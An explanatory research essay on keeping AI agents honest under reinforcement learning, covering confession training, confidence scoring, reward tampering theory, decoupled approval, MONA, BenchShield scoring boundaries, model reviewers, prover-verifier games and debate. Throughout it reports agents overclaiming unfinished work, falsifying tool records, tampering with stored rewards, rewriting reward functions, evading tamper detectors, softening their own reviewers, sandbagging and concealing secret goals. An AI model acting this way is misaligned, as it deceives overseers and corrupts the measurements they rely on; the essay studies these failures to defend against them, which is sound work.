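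This worked partly because the questions had known answers, so the grader could recognise errors reliably. File reviews lack such answers, and a grader that reads only the final report misses many false claims. If it catches 30% of them, an overclaim earns an average of 0.4 under the same three values, while an admission earns 0. Admitting failure earns more than overclaiming only if the grader catches more than half of the false claims.

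### Scoring stated confidence

A model can also give an answer and state how likely it is to be right. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat q$ be the stated probability. One suitable reward is

$$R = y - (y - \hat q)^2$$

The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. If the model is in fact right with probability $q$, its average reward is

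$$q - q(1 - \hat q)^2 - (1 - q)\hat q^2$$

which is highest when $\hat q = q$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. The separate $y$ is necessary because a reward for accurate confidence alone would give full marks to a model that deliberately answered wrongly and stated a confidence of zero.

An agent could use the same method in its final report by stating the probability that it opened all 40 files. But a grader would then have to supply the value of $y$. Suppose the grader accepts 70% of false claims. An agent that knows it skipped 15 files would maximize its expected reward by stating a 70% probability that it opened them all. Training would therefore teach the agent to predict the grader's verdict rather than report whether it did the work.

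### Confessions

In all these schemes, an admission competes with a claim of success for the same reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that avoids this competition. A confession is a second report that the model writes after its main answer when prompted by a system message. It has three parts: a list of the instructions and goals the answer should have met, an analysis of whether it met each one, and a list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

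During training, one reward is for the main answer, including its correctness, style and helpfulness. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score applies to the confession alone, so admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the main answer. Developers don't need to tell the reward model in advance whether the model broke a rule, so they can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

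OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating, breaking instructions and inventing facts. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half of them.

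OpenAI reports that almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the user stays uninformed whether the model was confused or dishonest.

The reward model that grades confessions can also make mistakes, which a model could learn to exploit, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so the trick earns more in the main answer. In the confession, falsely denying the trick might also succeed half the time, but the model can instead admit it and point to the line of code that performs it. Honesty earns more if the reward model accepts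 such an admission more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by deliberately using a weak judge, one that was bad at counting, for both rewards. The model had to write texts in which each sentence had a set number of words, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right, and the judge increasingly accepted texts that broke the rule. The confessions became more accurate over the same period, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

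Barak and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each is to check. A judge that can't reliably count the words in a whole letter can still check one sentence the confession points out. A confession in a file review could similarly list the 15 unopened files, which a grader could look up in the trace much more easily than it could find the gap itself. But the model has to recognise "open every file" as one of its instructions. Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about and leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

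Confessions may become more important as chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Confessions worked even when the model gave its main answer without any written reasoning, but they aren't yet a substitute for chains of thought. In a preliminary comparison by Barak and colleagues, monitors that read the confession often did worse than monitors that read the chain of thought, partly because many of the tests measured subtle influences on an answer rather than misconduct.

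### Whether training made the confessions more honest

A model without this training might confess just as well. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly reliably before the training, and the tests tempted it to misbehave in its main answer but gave it little reason to lie about this afterwards. If its confessions were mostly honest to begin with, the training may only have made them more thorough. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the method can make a dishonest model honest.

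OpenAI's researchers accept much of this objection. They found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's incorrect confessions. They reply that the model probably didn't just learn what the training judge rewarded, because the tests used unfamiliar tasks and a different judge, which checked for one specific kind of misbehaviour. One of them also argued that trying harder to find out what went wrong is, for most purposes, close to being more honest.

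Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed to meet a goal because of the misbehaviour, and less likely to say it was unsure. Results differed between tests, and confessions seemed to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. Most of those cases were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it did so to avoid a rule against releasing models that scored too high.

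The experiment with the weak judge seems to be better evidence, because the model learned to cheat during training and still became more candid. However, OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment without the confession reward. Its researchers expect that the confessions would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start, or become less accurate. A sceptic can argue that they might have improved anyway, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it.

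A small independent reproduction used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on a similar word-counting task. The confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, but the model still wrote false word counts in 81–95% of cases. The setup was easier than OpenAI's in two ways. The prompt asked the model to write a word count after each sentence, because the cheating didn't arise by itself. The confessions were also scored by a program that counted the words, so the reproduction doesn't test whether training still favors honest confessions when the judge is weak.

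The reproduction also tested the confessions under pressure. They remained about as honest when the prompt mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. When instructed to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, the model confessed honestly in only about 3% of cases where it had broken the rule. Models without confession training stopped making most of their errors when they had to number every word before confessing. This supports OpenAI's view that many wrong confessions come from failing to check the work.

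### Teaching a model to admit its own mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) provide better evidence about dishonest models in *Spilling the Beans*. They used supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-4.1 to imitate 770 short conversations rather than training it with a reward. In half of these, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

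The researchers tested the model on four much longer tasks, in which its instructions contained a secret goal and an order not to reveal it. In one, the user wanted flights for conference visitors, and the model was supposed to book only American Airlines despite much higher prices. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model reliably admitted it. Using its answers to detect secret goals gave an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without one. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

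These tests involved real pressure to lie, and the training examples had nothing to do with secret goals. But the effect depended on training the model to make the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already written into the conversation, it revealed no details on any task. They suggest that learning to give wrong answers also made the model less truthful about them, so training on honest admissions had some dishonesty to correct. In a separate check, a version trained only to give some wrong answers judged them correctly 72% of the time, down from 99%. If they are right, the objection to OpenAI's experiment becomes more serious, because a model that already confesses honestly in its training tasks may learn little from being rewarded for it.

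The effect also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. Li and colleagues built another set of examples from very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, mostly eliminated the effect, while training it to call them true restored much of it. A developer who rewards agents for admitting errors they had no way of noticing may therefore not be teaching them honesty. Admissions about unopened files are better suited to such training, because the agent's context contains a record of which files it opened.

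The fine-tuned model may have revealed its secret goals partly because it had become less likely to obey the developer, including when told to keep a secret. It followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting request from the user in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but probably wasn't the main cause. The secret goals also came from the prompt, and a model might be less able to report a habit it picked up in training, such as claiming that unfinished work is complete.

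Fine-tuning did not make the model less likely to pursue its secret goal, and a monitor was no better at catching it. Li and colleagues also left the working agent unchanged and questioned a fine-tuned copy about the agent's transcript. The copy detected secret goals slightly less well and revealed fewer details, but it did much better than the original model. A developer could question such a copy without any risk that the fine-tuning would affect the agent's work.

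### Why the misconduct still pays

Confessions have the same limitation. OpenAI states that they reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. This is because the reward for the confession is separate from the reward for the final report. In the example with made-up numbers, an agent that can't do the work earns 0.4 on average for an overclaim and 0.2 for an admission in its final report. Rewarding the confession doesn't change either number, so training still favours the overclaim, and the agent earns a second reward for revealing it. Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

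Developers could take back the main report's reward whenever an agent confesses, but this would undermine the method. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time and a false denial 50% of the time, and an accepted confession earns 1. Honesty then earns 0.4 more than denial on average, which is less than the agent would lose if the main report had earned 1. Applying the loss only to the main report would protect the confession's own reward, but training would then discourage the misconduct that agents confess and leave the misconduct they overlook.

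Developers can instead use confessions to find faults in their graders. If many agents confess to leaving files unopened, the developer can have the main report's grader check the trace to see which files were opened. The grader would check every run, whether or not the agent confessed, so agents would lose reward for overclaiming but not for confessing honestly.

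## Keeping the agent from influencing its own measurement

A grader that checks the trace to see which files the agent opened can catch a false report only if the trace is accurate. If the agent can alter the trace, the tests or the stored score, even a careful verifier may grade false evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It found falsified tool records in some transcripts, 7% of those examined according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

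### Rewards that differ from what happened

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, provide a mathematical model of the problem. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent receives an observed reward:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The corruption function $C_s$ maps the true reward in a state to the reward the agent observes. It may leave the reward unchanged in most states. In one example, a household robot observes the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because water short-circuits its sensor. The model treats software bugs, deceived supervisors and deliberate interference alike, since all of them make the observed reward differ from the true reward.

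Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. They prove that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function cancels the reversal. Both worlds produce the same observations, so the agent behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so doing well in one world requires doing badly in the other. More experience doesn't help because the observations never differ.

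Placing no limits on corruption is an extreme assumption, but agents can also fail under milder ones. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move freely and many states have high rewards. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible. The same is true of an agent that maximizes its best estimate of the true reward, because it can't find out which states are corrupt.

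Random verifier errors are less harmful than errors the agent causes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyses a case in which, with probability $p$, the verifier reverses its verdicts on all of an agent's attempts at a task. On average, this multiplies each advantage by $1 - 2p$, so with a 20% error rate, training still pushes in the right direction, at 60% of its normal strength. This result applies only to that kind of error. When the agent's own actions cause the error, the runs containing those actions get inflated scores, so training makes the actions more likely.

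### Independent information about the same state

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so it has no other evidence that could reveal a falsely high reward there. Everitt and colleagues show how a second source of information can help.

Suppose there are two states, and at most one of them gives false readings. The agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. Now suppose the agent can read both rewards from either state, and it reads 0 and 1 both times. The true rewards must then be 0 and 1, because any other combination would require both states to give false readings.

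More generally, suppose at most $q$ states give false readings. The agent can learn every true reward if each one is visible from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, so three states are enough when at most one gives false readings.

A developer could apply this idea by keeping several records of the same event, such as the agent's trace, the database's log and a confirmation from the service the agent used. But the guarantee holds only if the number of records that can be wrong at once is limited. Three logs written by the same program provide little protection if a single fault can change all of them.

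The grader also has to use the extra information correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with a game in which a scorekeeper reports the result of each round. The scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, and the payouts may also change. One independently verified result is enough to tell whether the scorekeeper is honest.

Given that result, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 identified every dishonest scorekeeper, but it also labelled an honest one dishonest 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. It made no such errors when the prompt stated the answer, so misunderstanding the question does not explain them. The models in this test were older and had to answer with one letter without reasoning, so current models may do much better. But a grader with this bias would penalise honest agents even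 when given an accurate record.

### Judging one action and carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes which action receives the feedback. In its setting, a supervisor rates actions by how good their long-term consequences are likely to be. Normally the supervisor rates the same action the agent carries out, so an action that interferes with the recorded rating can raise its own score.

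With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy $\pi$. It carries out the first, $a$, and the supervisor rates the second, $k$. Training then changes the probability of $k$.

Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true rating of $k$ in state $s$. Carrying out $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, where interference may add some amount $c_{s'}$ to the recorded rating. The average training update is proportional to

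$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the interference term separates from this direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last factor equals $\sum_k \nabla\pi(k\mid s)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. On average, the update is therefore the same as it would be without interference.

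Suppose an agent chooses between working and tampering with equal probability. The supervisor rates work 1 and tampering 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the system records. In ordinary training, work scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action the supervisor rates, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Work then scores 6 and tampering 5, so training favours work.

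The derivation assumes that interference adds the same amount to every rating. If tampering instead added 10 only to ratings of tampering, work would score 1 and tampering would still score 5. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method might still work if actions that raise only their own ratings were rare enough. In the example, tampering would score less than work if the agent chose it less than 10% of the time.

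The supervisor's ratings must also be accurate. If the rated action is to submit a report that falsely says "I reviewed all 40 files" and the supervisor believes it, the report gets a high rating even though nobody has tampered with the record. Decoupling protects a rating after the supervisor gives it but can't correct a mistaken one. It may also make rating harder, because the supervisor has to predict the consequences of an action the agent may never carry out.

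### Tests of decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Movable objects in the same world stored the feedback, so the agent could change it. The true return in the table is the number of apples collected, with large ones worth more.

| Training method | Runs with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
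| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with rewards the agent cannot reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row serves as a baseline, because that agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the stored feedback and its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Much of the improvement over standard training came before decoupling, from switching to approval and training the agent to consider only the rating of its next action. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

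The penalty failed even though the detector had previously caught all tampering by an agent it hadn't encountered before. The agent trained against the detector learned to avoid detection and tampered unnoticed in 46% of runs.

The results come from two training runs per method, with ratings provided by a program that had learned from the true rewards. Human supervisors would make more mistakes and could not rate nearly as many steps as the roughly 100 million that training took.

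### Approval that does not wait for the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related method for language models, called MONA. It trains each step only on that step's own reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The final score doesn't reinforce earlier steps, so making a later score easier to obtain adds nothing to an early step's reward.

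In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored with the model's own tests. After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy. Its code scored high on these tests but did badly on better ones it had never seen. Training with MONA led to lower scores but better code.

The overseer must judge a step without seeing its result. In a loan-approval task, Farquhar and colleagues instead let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and rated each step by the outcome. The model learned to influence the copy's decision, and the reward hacking returned.

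This puts MONA in tension with verifiers, which judge work by its actual results. It also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. MONA could remove the incentive to prepare misleading evidence early in a run, but not the incentive to write a false sentence in the final report. Because it can also stop agents from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

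Some experimental evidence suggests that language models can learn to tamper with rewards without direct training to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new setting, the models then rewrote their own reward function in less than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behavior. The review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise in normal training.

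### A boundary around the score

Developers can also keep the agent from accessing the scoring system. In a coding task, for example, the agent works on its own copy of the project and submits only its changes. A separate machine applies these changes to a clean copy, runs tests the agent hasn't seen, and stores the score where the agent can't change it.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, built software that checks whether a task has such a boundary and whether a particular run respected it. They set one requirement for each way in which a score can become misleading:

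| Part of the run | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Hidden tests and answers stay out of its reach |
| What the agent controls | It can't change anything the scoring relies on |
| What the agent submits | Only the files named as deliverables reach the scoring |
| How the outcome is computed | A crash, timeout or unreadable result never counts as success |
| Where the reward is recorded | The score comes only from the trusted check |
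| What carries over | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't help later runs |
| What the result means | An accepted result shows that the agent did the intended task |

Software can check the first six requirements, but the last needs judgement.

Before a run, BenchShield examines the task's files and settings and maps who can read or change what. It then traces every path by which the agent could influence the score or obtain protected information. During the run, it collects records from the software that hosts the agent. These show what the agent submitted, what the scoring process read and where the score came from. BenchShield uses language models for questions that need interpretation, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers, but they can't change the recorded events.

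Agents don't always use an open path. In one task, agents had to work out which customer records belonged to the same company or person. One agent did this from the records and another copied the grouping from leaked answers, but both received full marks. BenchShield therefore has separate verdicts for runs with no open path, runs in which the agent left an open path unused, runs in which the agent used or tried a forbidden path, and runs with too little evidence to decide.

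### How well the boundary check worked

Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three benchmarks, and three people reviewed each run. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314, or 69%. Some of the exploits were deliberately elicited, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. The median first attempt at reward hacking came 60% of the way through a run, typically after legitimate work, so inspecting only the starting conditions would not show what the agent later did.

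Using only the task files, BenchShield found every link in 77–100% of the known exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, an earlier scanner, found 23–94% with the same underlying model.

A second test covered 144 runs, some honest and some containing known exploits. BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 and was right in 121, or 96%. It never certified a run with an exploit as clean, but it labelled two such runs as having an open path that the agent had not used. In three honest runs, it wrongly reported an exploit. A language model given the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but none of the host's records, was right only 36% of the time.

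Zheng and colleagues then estimated how many of the vulnerable tasks each standard safeguard would have protected by itself.

| Safeguard | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Scoring in a separate environment | Closes the known routes in 82–95% of tasks that violate any of the first three requirements or the reward requirement |
| Hiding test files until scoring | Achieves most of the same benefit for hidden information |
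| Making task files read-only | Protects about a third of tasks where the agent could change what the scoring relies on |
| Running the agent without administrator rights | Protects roughly half of tasks with exposed information or changeable scoring files |
| Blocking network access | Protects about 2% |
| Starting each attempt in a fresh environment | Protects none |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse. A fresh environment for each attempt removes leftovers from earlier runs, but the agent may still share that environment with the scoring system. Moving the scoring elsewhere separates the two. The estimates assume that the agent would not have looked for another way to influence its score, so the safeguards could be less effective than estimated. No safeguard helped when the scoring treated a failure as success or accepted a result that didn't fulfil the task.

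These experiments evaluated runs but did not use BenchShield in the reward for training agents. BenchShield depends on trusted components, including the host computer, and a fault in them could cause it to wrongly judge a run clean.

### Logs outside the agent's reach

The difference between 96% and 36% suggests that host records are very valuable, although the first figure excludes runs without a verdict. A transcript may show that an agent edited a file without showing whether the scoring read it.

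BenchShield's host records don't cover the agent's commands and file edits, which take place inside the agent's own environment. BenchShield reconstructs these from messages sent by the agent's client software, and it withholds a clean verdict if it can't interpret a command. For the 40-file review, the most useful independent record would be a log of file reads kept by a server outside the agent's environment. A developer would have to route every read through that server and store the results.

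BenchShield can check the recorded events in less than two minutes without a language model. The full process costs about $5–10 a run, mostly because of the models that interpret evidence. Checking 8,000 training runs this way would cost $40,000–80,000, so a developer might check the recorded events of every run and use the full process only on a sample. Developers also have to convert their tasks to the format that BenchShield supports.

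### Hidden tests

Hidden tests can reveal that an agent has merely learned to pass the visible ones, but only if the agent can't find the hidden ones. In a 2025 discussion of cheating in evaluations, the US standards agency NIST describes agents that solved coding tasks with information from later versions of the same project. It also cites tests in which blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%, because some of their earlier success had come from looking up answers.

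Someone has to write the hidden tests and check that they are fair. An honest agent can fail if the tests include a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. Hidden tests also become less useful with repeated use, because scores and error messages reveal something about them. In the MONA experiment, the better tests exposed the bad code partly because training had never rewarded the model for passing them. If the researchers had then used those tests as the reward, they would have needed another set to measure progress.

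### Clean re-runs

In a clean re-run, the grader takes only the submitted product and runs it in an environment the agent has never touched. This catches code that works only because of something the agent left on its own machine, as well as test results the agent reported but never obtained. The grader has to set up and run the product again, which takes little computation for a short program but may double the computation needed for a long experiment.

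The grader also needs enough information to repeat the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Seeds fix a program's random choices, so without them, a different result on a rerun may be due to chance.

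Some actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, can't be repeated safely. A grader can replay them in a simulated service or check the real service's record, but the simulation may behave differently from the real service, and the record may not be available.

Bad work can pass even a clean re-run. In one case Zheng and colleagues studied, a separate verifier rebuilt a mathematics project from scratch and still gave full marks to an invalid proof. The developer therefore has to restrict what a submission may contain and examine both where the check runs and what it proves.

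## Work that is hard to check

Rerunning a program shows whether it works, but no such test exists for a business strategy, a long policy analysis or a choice between research projects. Software can confirm that a report quotes its sources correctly and that its sums add up, but not that the agent asked the right question or weighed the evidence sensibly. An expert could judge that, but often only by repeating much of the work. Even in AI research, where outsiders can inspect the code, Ding and colleagues found in their survey that only 38% of 24 automated research systems had a stated method for checking whether a result was new.

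### Rewarding only what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure performance better on some than on others. Paying for measured results makes the worker put more effort into the measured tasks and, if the tasks compete for the same time and attention, less into the others. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, may lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity, which the tests don't measure. The best contract may therefore tie little or no pay to the scores, even if the scores are accurate.

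A small example shows how this could affect an agent. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort for a research report. It spends $x$ on checkable work, such as calculations and citations, and $y$ on deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The report's true value is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, so each extra unit of effort on either part adds less than the one before. The grader measures the checkable part perfectly but notices only a fraction $w$ of the value of good judgement:

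$$R = \sqrt{x} + w\sqrt{y}$$

The agent earns the most when $y = w^2 x$.

| Weight on judgement, $w$ | Effort on checkable work | Effort on judgement | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Suppose that before this training the agent spent four units on each part, a habit it learned from examples of careful human work. Its reports were worth 4.00. If $w$ is below one third, training makes the reports worse, even though the agent puts in more effort and the grader makes no mistakes about the part it can measure.

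A developer could lower the reward for checkable work until it counts the same as work that is hard to check. The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model might respond to weaker incentives by working less. This is less of a concern with GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group, so mainly the relative weights matter. Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing the job, so that strong incentives for measurable tasks don't draw effort from the rest. A developer could give the analysis to a separate agent and grade it by slower methods.

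The example applies when effort spent on one part leaves less for the other, as it would if training penalised long runs. An agent that could give both parts enough effort would not have to neglect its judgement, but the reward would do little to improve that judgement.

Ryan Greenblatt's observations in the Redwood Research essay fit this pattern. The agents skipped hard-to-check parts of tasks, avoided testing whether a whole program worked, and preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing. They also seemed to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, though Greenblatt suspects this has partly different causes.

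### Asking another model to review the work

When no test exists, a developer can ask a second model to review the work. Greenblatt tried this extensively, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on very difficult tasks, and described the results in April 2026. The reviewing models gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if Greenblatt told them not to trust the agent's own description. On harder tasks, write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't. Runs with cheating and exaggeration could look better to a reviewer than runs with more progress.

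In one project, several agents worked separately on raising the same score, and Greenblatt asked another model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored well because it cheated blatantly, but the model didn't clearly mention this. It reported the cheating immediately when asked, but by then Greenblatt had wasted time having it merge and tune the approaches.

Agents could also weaken the review itself. When they launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave instructions that led to much less critical reviews. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, agents often replied that they had left it for the future, or that they had run out of time even though there was no time limit. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. Developers can at least prevent the first problem by writing the reviewers' instructions themselves.

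Reviewers found more cheating when Greenblatt told them which kind to look for, so someone has to anticipate it. Even then, they occasionally missed that kind. Greenblatt designed prompts and reviews for specific failures, and together they solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if it had already gone through repeated AI reviews, perhaps because the agents had adapted to them. These are one user's impressions, not results from a controlled experiment.

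*SoundnessBench* (2026) measures how much the instructions matter. With a standard prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound, while accepting all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. The average of the two rates rose from about 53% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model became somewhat better at telling the proposals apart as well as stricter.

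### Can models recognise good research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested newer models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

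Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 77%, using scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the researcher who set the answer. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

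The models gave too much credit to proposals that directly answered the question they were written for, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

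A judge that is right 60% of the time could still be useful in training if its mistakes were random. Under the simple error model in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, training would push in the right direction at a fifth of its normal strength. But these mistakes are partly predictable, so an agent could get a higher reward by echoing the question than by finding a better idea.

The human standard is also uncertain, since the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and without selecting for confidence. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the models had no chance to discuss their choices. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed theirs.

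With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agent tests, so skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good research judgement.

Models also seem better at presenting research ideas than at choosing them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Published papers are a demanding comparison because researchers rarely publish ideas that failed. Still, a grader swayed by presentation would miss much of the difference.

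### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) tries to convince a weaker one (the verifier). According to *Verify to Amplify* (2026), both models learn in the original 2022 version.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the idea to mathematics problems with known answers. The prover earns reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for convincing solutions that contain a subtle error. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart, and the process repeats.

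Suppose the verifier has learned that the sneaky prover tends to hide its errors in long, obscure steps. It might then score a correct but obscure solution 0.6 and a correct, clear one 0.9. The helpful prover gets a higher reward for the clear solution, so it learns to write clearly. The sneaky prover has to find a new way to hide its errors, which the verifier must then learn to detect.

In the experiments, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions, so the verifier had become harder to fool. The researchers also attacked the verifier with separately trained sneaky provers, but acknowledge that these tests were far from complete. To test whether the training helped humans too, they had people with limited time judge solutions from different rounds.

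A model trained to be both correct and easy to check may solve fewer problems, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models. One solves the problem and doesn't change during training, while the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions seemed easier to follow, though the researchers have not yet measured this improvement with human readers. They also suggest that the earlier single-model method may have lost accuracy partly because the model didn't reason before writing its solution.

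None of these games trained agents that use tools. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it tests tool-using agents as provers. In each of 100 cases from 15 families of problems, the agent must convince a formal verifier that its answer is right. Agents needed tools to complete the practical tasks, and their success depended heavily on the guidance they received. But the study didn't train the agents in a game, and it relied on a formal verifier, which doesn't exist for a business strategy.

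### Debate

In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. The same model plays both roles, called Alice and Bob. Alice solves a mathematics problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest, so if six votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Bob therefore has an incentive to point out errors that the judge would otherwise miss.

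The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers compared debate with two other rewards and measured accuracy on problems not used in training.

| What determined Alice's reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge who read only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who read the solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answer | 77.3% |

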